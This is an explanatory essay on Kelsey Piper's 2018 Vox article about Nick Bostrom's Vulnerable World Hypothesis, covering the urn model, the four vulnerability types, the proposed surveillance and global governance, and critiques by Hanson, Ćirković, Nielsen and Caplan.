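# Kelsey Piper's 2018 Vox article on Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

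## What Piper's article says, and the urn of inventions it explains

*How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* is an article by the American journalist Kelsey Piper, published on the news site Vox on 19 November 2018. Piper explains a working paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some future invention would by default destroy the civilization that makes it, and what could prevent that. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is the claim that such an invention lies ahead unless the world changes a great deal first.

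Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and had written *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI. Piper was a staff writer for Future Perfect, a Vox section written from the viewpoint of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. She had founded the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student and already took this kind of question seriously.

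Piper starts with Bostrom's picture of invention as a lottery and the claim that people have survived it so far by luck. The main example is nuclear weapons, which turned out to be hard to build, and Piper retells Bostrom's thought experiment about a world in which they were easy to build. Piper adds that even if hardly anyone would want to use such a weapon, a large enough population will contain a few people who would. Halting technological progress may be neither possible nor desirable. Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, with far stronger policing and global governance for the worst cases. Piper has doubts about the surveillance this would require, and cites the economist Robin Hanson on the dangers of stronger global governance.

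Hanson (2018) wrote about the paper before Piper did, in a blog post of 16 November titled *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Three days later, Hanson added a note saying that Vox had quoted from the post. The post also contains long extracts from the working paper, which is the version Piper read. Bostrom published a revised version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in *Global Policy*. Hanson's extracts show that the 2018 version already contained the central pieces: the hypothesis, the four types of vulnerability, and Bostrom's statement that proving the hypothesis true was not the main purpose.

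According to Piper's headline, the danger is rising. Bostrom's thesis is weaker. As Hanson observed at the time, Bostrom does not claim in the paper that our world is actually vulnerable.

### The urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and nobody can put it back once it has been drawn. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls are moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad. An article in FBK Magazine, from an Italian research foundation, gives the oral rehydration solution that saved millions of people from diarrheal disease as an example of a white ball, and nuclear fission, which led to both power stations and the bombing of Hiroshima, as an example of a gray one. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

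Bostrom thinks the inventions drawn from the urn so far have been overwhelmingly good for humans, though he concedes in a note that factory farming makes the balance for animals harder to judge. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. No invention has yet been a black ball for humanity as a whole, but some have destroyed civilizations, usually not the ones that invented them. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom's closest examples of self-destruction are local societies such as Easter Island's, which may have collapsed after cutting down their own forests.

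Bostrom explains this record by saying: "We have just been lucky." If the urn holds no black balls, nobody needed luck, and Bostrom does not claim to know what it holds. The claim is easier to defend if it means that research went ahead before anyone had checked how dangerous the results could be. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew whether a bomb would need rare materials or common ones. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. That was a fact of physics, which no government or laboratory had checked before the research went ahead. Read this way, the claim seems right. Bostrom repeated it in a later popular essay in Aeon, written with Matthew van der Merwe, which also uses the urn and the Szilard example.

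### The hypothesis

Put loosely, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi ...". Bostrom puts no number on "extremely likely" or "sufficiently".

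The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for roughly the world as it is. It has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a grave crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
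- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' inability to fully control what individuals do. Every well-run state forbids murder, yet murders still happen in all of them. Societies can tolerate that failure rate as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

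Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation". The event must be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by at most 15 per cent, on the estimates Bostrom cites, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

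This threshold is very high by historical standards but still well short of extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He sets it aside because the paper is about whether the consequences of staying in the default condition could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe could be that bad without killing everyone.

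Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", but adds that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This rules out only confident denial, so a reader can accept it and still think the hypothesis is probably false. Bostrom also points out that a true hypothesis would not mean that civilization is doomed, because its definition allows for a way to avoid that outcome.

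### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by how the harm would come about. The categories differ largely in who, if anyone, would need unusual motives for it to happen.

In a **Type-1** vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom calls this "easy nukes", after the thought experiment that Piper retells. How easy the destruction has to be depends on how much damage each act can do. If a semi-skilled team of five could make only one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. But if the team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years in the default condition.

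In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do it. The example is a Cold War with a few facts changed. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because neither could expect to find all the other's missile submarines. Many nuclear strategists credit this ability with stabilizing the standoff. If some technology had made submarines easy to track, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, whichever side fired first would have come through relatively unscathed, or at least believed it would, and mutual fear could have set off a war. Bostrom adds in a note that advances in remote sensing, data processing and other fields already threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

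**Type-2b** involves far more actors, each with a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the expected 3 or so. No single driver or factory owner could cause that much warming, but together they could cause it without any of them wanting to.

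The last type, **Type-0**, is the hidden accident, in which a technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed and discovering the technology leads to devastation by default. In 1942, for example, Edward Teller, a physicist in the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this. The written report still ended with the statement that further work on the subject was "highly desirable".

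Nine years later, in 1954, American scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test. They predicted that the bomb, an early lithium-based thermonuclear design, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one isotope, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed more than lithium-6, and the yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

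Bostrom uses Castle Bravo, which was not itself a black ball, to show that competent scientists can get a calculation of this kind badly wrong through one mistaken assumption. He considers it lucky that the error occurred there and not in the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A single case does establish that good physicists working on dangerous technology make such errors, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

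Bostrom admits that even if the air had ignited, it would have been an imperfect example of Type-0. Suppose the bomb's designers had known that there was a 1 per cent risk and that ten more years of study would resolve it. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Rivalry would then have contributed as much to the disaster as ignorance, making it closer to Type-2a. Bostrom counts a case as truly Type-0 only if the key actors would have proceeded even with proper coordination, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. A clearer example would be a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists think there is practically no chance of this. Bostrom replies that if it did happen, the most likely reason would be a hidden flaw in their analysis.

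### How well the urn holds up

If every draw from the urn has the same chance p of producing a black ball, and the draws are independent, then the chance of n safe draws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one black ball is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 63 per cent. As n grows, this chance approaches 100 per cent for any p above zero. These numbers, like the others below, are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p and it is unclear what should count as one draw.

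The same formula limits how plausibly a safe record can be put down to luck. If p were 0.001, a run of 1,000 safe draws would still happen 37 per cent of the time, so it would be only weak evidence against a risk of that size. If p were 0.01, such a run would happen about 4 times in 100,000, so it would be strong evidence against a constant risk that high. The record is evidence at all only if the balls still to come resemble the ones already drawn, which someone worried about new biotechnology would dispute.

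The weakest part of the urn model is its fixed p. In an online effective altruist discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the urn makes disaster look inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing, and could push people towards restricting science more than the facts warrant. The reader granted that Bostrom does not draw this conclusion. The proposed fix was to let each drawn ball change the colours of those still in the urn. A protective invention would lighten some of the gray and black ones. For example, a century of progress in medicine has lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by humans.

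If p starts at 0.001 again but halves with each draw, the chances run 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on, and add up to less than 0.002. The total risk therefore stays below 0.2 per cent however many draws people make, compared with 63 per cent after a thousand draws from the fixed urn.

Halving is a very generous assumption, though. A black ball is avoidable in the long run only if the chances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Suppose the chance at the k-th draw is 0.001 divided by k. The chance falls towards zero, and the total risk after 1,000 draws is only about 0.75 per cent, but the sum grows without limit, so a black ball is certain eventually, though the wait would be extremely long. Inventions can also raise the chance of a black ball. Bostrom gives DNA synthesis machines as an example of an enabling technology that could bring dangerous developments closer. If each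 draw raised the next draw's chance by 1 per cent of its value, the total risk would pass one half after about 208 draws, against 693 with a fixed chance. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that continued invention must end in a black ball. Whether real inventions lower the chance faster than they raise it is an empirical question, and neither Bostrom nor the critic has the data to answer it.

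Bostrom considers the basic urn too simple and amends it in several ways. He gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people get some warning of a ball's colour before they draw it. Without any warning, differential technological development would make no sense, because nobody could tell which research to slow down. Strings or elastic bands connect some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. The urn is also long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others. For example, a society is unlikely to have both jet planes and flint axes.

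Bostrom's last and least comforting amendment replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once for "gold and glory, and citations". Warning textures help much less here, because one group's restraint does not bind the others. The earlier formula applies, with research groups in place of draws. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of pulling a ball that feels dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Bostrom adds in a note that as the number of independent actors grows, the probability that at least one of them acts tends to one.

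A ball's colour also depends on the order of the draws and the condition of the society that makes them. Bostrom includes the words "by default" in his definition and writes of vulnerabilities that open and close. One opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technique, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to use the technique. The same discovery could wreck a world that has no defence against it and do moderate harm in one that built the defence ten years earlier.

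## Bostrom's case for preventive policing and global governance

In the 2019 version of the paper, Bostrom argues that mild remedies would all fail against some possible black balls. He concludes that a civilization that wants protection against black balls in general, including unforeseen ones, needs highly reliable preventive policing and effective global governance, the two abilities missing from the semi-anarchic default condition. He accepts that narrower measures would deal with many particular dangers, and recommends several of them, but thinks that nothing narrower covers the whole range.

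### Easy nukes

The central thought experiment starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom then supposes that Szilard had also realized that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would make a nuclear bomb.

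Szilard tries secrecy first. Other physicists will stumble on the idea sooner or later, so he has to persuade them not to publish. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. The real Szilard did persuade some colleagues to withhold their work on fission, but others wanted to publish or thought openness was sacred.

Szilard and Albert Einstein then write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real government eventually built a bomb, but the government in the story bans nuclear physics outside high-security government laboratories, and it cannot tell the courts or the public why. Physics departments close. Out-of-work physicists wonder what the secret is, and some work it out. One shows off by telling a colleague, and another publishes because the ban seems wrong. Even if none of them talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

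The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, but no modern economy can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, especially after a few cities had been destroyed, but broken glass would remain for years and some people would have hidden supplies. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the police execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

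As Bostrom says, nobody can make a bomb this way. The story matters only if something like it could have been true, and *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives some reason to think that intuition is a poor guide to whether it could. Electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Nielsen also sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, and burning the whole surface would seem absurd. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could do it. If the chemistry is right, a world can be vulnerable under the real laws of physics without anyone suspecting it, though the example is little evidence of how likely that is on Earth.

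### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If a tenth of them each managed to build a bomb and use it on a city, they would destroy 800 cities without having to coordinate. Their motives could include ideological hatred, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen.

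The figure is a guess. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which shows that such people exist but not how many there are. How much the number matters depends on the weapon. At one person in a billion, the expected number of attackers is 8, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 3,000, assuming each person's chance of being one is independent. Eight attackers with city-destroying bombs would cause horrific damage, but far less than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, while a single attacker could exceed it with a germ that kills billions from one release.

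The same arithmetic shows why Bostrom asks so much of the police. If they stop 99 per cent of 8,000 bombers, 80 still get through. If a single success is enough, the police can miss no more than about one attacker in 11,500 to have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000.

### Why the weaker remedies fall short

Halting all technological development would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere in the world. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

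Bostrom is much more favourable to differential technological development. Even if every possible invention will eventually arrive, a defence is most useful when it comes before the weapon. He therefore thinks researchers should avoid laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium, and work on areas such as monitoring disease outbreaks. Even a month's delay is worthwhile if every month without a defence carries a risk. But for some technologies attack may always be easier than defence, and delay cannot solve that problem.

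Nielsen observes that Bostrom doesn't solve the problem of how to get the market to follow this principle. Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and Nielsen would rather not depend on altruism alone. One possible fix is a tax on technologies that harm third parties.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on steering technology too early. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic finding a faulty part by using a good mental map of the car. But nobody has seen a black ball, so the mappers would lack the experience a mechanic gets from thousands of broken cars. A good map would also help an attacker find black balls. Bostrom likewise warns that risk assessment in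 general can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

Secrecy can at best delay the spread of a dangerous discovery, since others can make it independently. Efforts to suppress research can also backfire, and Bostrom thinks the controversy over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have drawn more attention to them. Restricting materials works well only when the ingredients are rare. Deterrence works on most people, but the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

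The last of these remedies is to change people's motives. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom claims that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is this low because he is uncertain how many attackers a black ball would require. The number could be one or a thousand, depending on the technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

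Bostrom does not write out the calculation. Let K be the number of attackers needed, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10ᴺ, and let R be the number of people willing and able to attack. Devastation follows if R is at least K, so for any R within that range, the probability of devastation is log₁₀(R)/N. Halving R lowers this probability by log₁₀(2)/N, or about 0.30/N, which is about 10 percentage points for N = 3 and 5 for N = 6.

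These match Bostrom's percentages if devastation was nearly certain to begin with. If it was less certain, the proportional cut is larger, at 0.30/log₁₀(R), which is about 8 per cent when R is 8,000 and 16 per cent when R is 80. The exact figures therefore depend on there being many capable attackers, but the main point holds because even 16 per cent is well below half.

Ćirković objects that the residual is not fixed and that policy could shrink it. He suggests that totalitarian societies radicalize a significant fraction of their members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. The idea is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and he has no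 data on how real attackers became radicalized.

Bostrom accepts that deradicalization might not reduce the number of would-be attackers to zero, but says it would still delay an attack. The length of the delay depends on how many people could act. If 8,000 people each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, the first attack would come after about five days on average, and halving their number would extend that to about nine days. The delay is much more useful in the first years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. He agrees that closer screening of job applicants could help at that stage.

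Motives matter more for Type-2a, where a handful of states hold the dangerous capability. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals were on terms like those between Finland and Sweden. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half the world, partly because most people give so little to global charity. If people became altruistic enough to resist any saving below 2 per cent, that would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. He acknowledges in a note that people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good, so the threshold could be higher.

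### Which remedy answers which vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability calls for preventive policing because the danger comes from individuals and small groups, while Type-2a calls for global governance. An international authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then carry out inspections, or keep its own arsenal in case a state rearmed. Better domestic surveillance would do little to help and might make things worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

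Type-2b vulnerabilities mostly require global governance too. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The main difficulty is getting every state to participate. An invention that made organized crime much easier to expand would be an exception, and might require closer policing.

Protecting against a germ that could kill billions from one release would require both preventive policing and global governance. Every state would have to police its own population almost perfectly, and some global authority would have to compel any state that refused, because one refusal would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

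In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe say that this authority could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no stand on which is best. The argument supports giving it only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization.

Bostrom says that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. The clearest exception is Type-0, where a technology carries a hidden danger, because better coordination does not reveal that danger. More caution could help, provided that less careful people did not then develop the technology anyway.

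### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors also monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind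 readers of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $87 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (somewhat more than $130 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom does not say which measure he means. At market rates, the annual cost would have to fall to about $113 per person to meet his 1 per cent figure.

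This difference hardly affects the argument. More importantly, the $140 price is hypothetical and not based on any costing. If a freedom officer cost $11,000 a year, roughly world GDP per head at market rates, the entire budget would pay for one officer per 80 people and leave nothing for the tags. With round-the-clock shifts, each officer on duty would be responsible for more than 300 people, so the software would have to do nearly all the monitoring. Bostrom adds that the system would plausibly save money overall by reducing crime, but he does not estimate the savings.

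Political support might come gradually, as people accept one convenient kind of monitoring after another, or suddenly, after an attack. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions locking up anyone judged, based on "unreliable indicators", to have a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. But if only one person in a million is a plotter, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times likelier for a plotter than for anyone else to reach 1 per cent, and unreliable indicators are unlikely to be that good.

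### Why build it before the threat appears

Bostrom doubts that waiting to act until a black ball is in sight would work, and his main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and removing most of the weapons would have greatly reduced it. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, while the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. In a note, he mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. States can therefore sometimes cooperate in time, but it would be rash to count on it.

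Surveillance raises the same problem, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning could be very short. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a blogger then explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The state might have days or even hours to respond. Bostrom also describes black balls that, for several years, only specialists could use, which would leave more time to prepare. The timing argument therefore depends on how likely a short warning is, and he gives no estimate.

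Bostrom's compromise is to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. A later government could turn it against its own citizens, and dismantling it would be difficult. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so lower the risk of totalitarianism. Even if the risk rose, he argues, protection against Type-1 threats might justify that.

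Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works and is also "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. The safeguard is also in tension with the timing argument. If the authorities have only hours to switch the system on, each party with a veto could delay them, but removing the vetoes would make abuse easier.

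### A reason in favour, and some smaller steps

Bostrom concludes that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, but not that they should favour them all things considered. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He says the strength of the reason to favour these measures is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He never gives that probability, so his argument does not establish how strong the reason is.

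His practical advice is more modest. Efforts to reduce the danger might start with the fields where black balls seem most likely, and biotechnology is his main example. Governments could track key materials and equipment, require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and make suppliers verify their customers. A few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals would not need their own machines. Bostrom and van der Merwe would also give the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, more money and the power to verify compliance. These measures don't require a freedom tag, but they would protect against only some possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

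## Objections from Piper and others, and how the article was received

Piper is less optimistic than Bostrom about universal surveillance. She argues in the Vox article that watching everyone would not stop the police from enforcing laws selectively, or governments from criminalizing legitimate conduct.

Selective enforcement would continue because someone would still have to choose which offences to pursue. Suppose one officer is on duty for every 300 people, roughly what Bostrom's hypothetical budget would allow, and each person commits one minor offence a day. There would be about 100 offences in an eight-hour shift, and the officer could follow up only a few. Recordings would have the benefit of clearing some people of false accusations. But if the officer singled out members of a disliked minority or critics of the mayor, the prosecutions would be unfair even though the evidence was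 accurate.

Bad laws would do more harm if they were perfectly enforced. Dozens of countries criminalize gay sex, and people can live under such laws partly because the police cannot see into their bedrooms. Bostrom concedes a similar point in the 2019 version of the paper, where he says surveillance could prevent people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lifestyles from taking refuge in anonymity.

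Bostrom's best reply is that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. But software that can recognize bomb-making could also recognize a banned religious service. His claim that the system would plausibly pay for itself also depends on using it for regular law enforcement. If the authorities could use it only against mass destruction, most of those savings would disappear. Piper's objections therefore hold against the High-tech Panopticon as Bostrom describes it, but would be weaker against a much narrower system that stayed narrow.

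### Hanson's objections

Hanson, whom Piper cites on global governance, calls himself a big fan of Bostrom. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he mainly objects that Bostrom looked for new advantages of stronger governance in his paper without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. Bostrom justifies this by saying the disadvantages are already well known. Hanson answers that the existing literature covers both sides, so anyone extending it into the far future should extend both. His objection seems fair because, although Bostrom says he is not giving an overall verdict, his readers still get a detailed account of only one side.

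Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", a legal saying about the danger of writing general rules with extreme cases in mind. Some extreme, unlikely scenarios favour more governance and others favour less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Suppose surveillance would prevent a catastrophe with probability p but cause a permanent tyranny with probability q, and the two are equally bad. Surveillance is then worthwhile if p is greater than q. If the estimates of p and q could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Surveillance could therefore be the wrong choice even if p were estimated to be ten times q.

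Bostrom could rightly reply that leaving the world as it is also means betting on p and q, but that doesn't make the estimates any better. Hanson would rather improve governance so that people could gain its benefits with fewer drawbacks. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions the policy response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios as a case worth studying.

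Hanson's most concrete objection is that he had yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage. Many people in technology were saying so in 2018, citing means such as guns, germs and hacking, but he had seen no data series with such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, whose index of how lethal weapons could be in theory rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

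The missing trend is evidence against a gradual rise in danger, which is a problem for Piper's headline. It is little evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows a black ball to arrive suddenly, without any earlier trend. A chart of the most powerful bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bomb of 1945, which was more than a thousand times stronger.

### Who first warned of a single point of failure

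Piper cites Hanson for the concern that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. Hanson's 2018 post does not contain the phrase "single point of failure". In it, he refers to disadvantages he had described in "two recent posts", but does not give their titles.

One of them may be an undated post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, about the risk that a world government would commit collective suicide. The post compares a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A reader applied an annual suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 to a world government and got a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only 26 per cent for 10,000 years. Nobody has shown that governments resemble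 individuals in this way, but the arithmetic is the same as for the urn because both involve a small risk repeated many times.

Other readers objected that rival states with nuclear weapons are the greater danger. The answer depends on how many governments would have to fail. If any one of ten independent states could destroy everyone, and each had the same annual risk as in the reader's example, the chance of surviving a century would fall to about 87 per cent. If all ten had to fail in the same year, the risk would be almost zero. Nuclear war is closer to the first case. Permanent worldwide tyranny is closer to the second, because a single free state could preserve an alternative. Hanson's worry is therefore more convincing about tyranny than about extinction.

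Bostrom does use the phrase in the 2019 version. He writes that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hanson's extracts from the 2018 version do not include this passage. They include Bostrom's remark that he would say almost nothing about the disadvantages, but the 2019 version also contains that remark, a few pages before the passage, so it is unclear whether Bostrom wrote the passage before or after Hanson's post.

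The worry that a world government could turn totalitarian predates both texts. In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan called movement towards world government the great political danger. He argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they can find committed successors, but while free countries exist, a regime must expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma. Caplan developed the idea in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. In an Econlib post about the chapter (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government that turned totalitarian, though he said he had never lost sleep over it. Hanson commented on that post, so both he and Bostrom had encountered the argument ten years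 before Piper's article.

Hanson returned to the subject in an Overcoming Bias post, *Will World Government Rot?*, which cites works from 2021 and calls global governance "a single point of failure for the globe". His new worry is slow decay. Large software systems become so interdependent that changing them gets too expensive, and their owners eventually replace them. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres and competitive industries, however, keep innovating because their failed parts die and others take over. Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrisome possibility, a world government that is competent but has bad values.

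### Surveillance under good rulers

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that surveillance would limit free thought, discourage people from being weird and perhaps erode trust, even if good people ran the system, it covered the whole world and worked extremely well, and the public had agreed to it democratically. The essay makes these assumptions to test a common defence of surveillance, that its dangers come from bad rulers.

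Bostrom accepts much of this. He says people who believe everything is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". But he predicts the opposite about trust, a climate in which new kinds of cooperation could flourish. Both effects are possible, since strangers would be safer to deal with if the system caught every cheat, but people would have fewer chances to show that they would have been honest anyway. Which effect would be larger is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between business and friendship.

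The essay also questions Bostrom's premises. One objection is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That would be reassuring if an attack needed many participants, but not if releasing a germ once were enough. Another objection is that technological development may not have to continue. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only about what happens if development does continue.

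The risk of totalitarianism rises once the essay stops assuming that rulers will be good. One of Bostrom's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, pointed out that the essay had presented Bostrom's argument as a case for surveillance alone, while the paper also calls for effective global governance. The correction is accurate, but it strengthens the objection. If Caplan is right that outside rivals help bring down totalitarian regimes, a strong global authority would remove one of the main protections against bad rulers.

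Nielsen offers the most constructive reply to these worries. He calls Bostrom's proposal an extreme solution and suspects there are other ways out, but thinks it is worth asking whether a surveillance system could increase liberty. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where appropriate.

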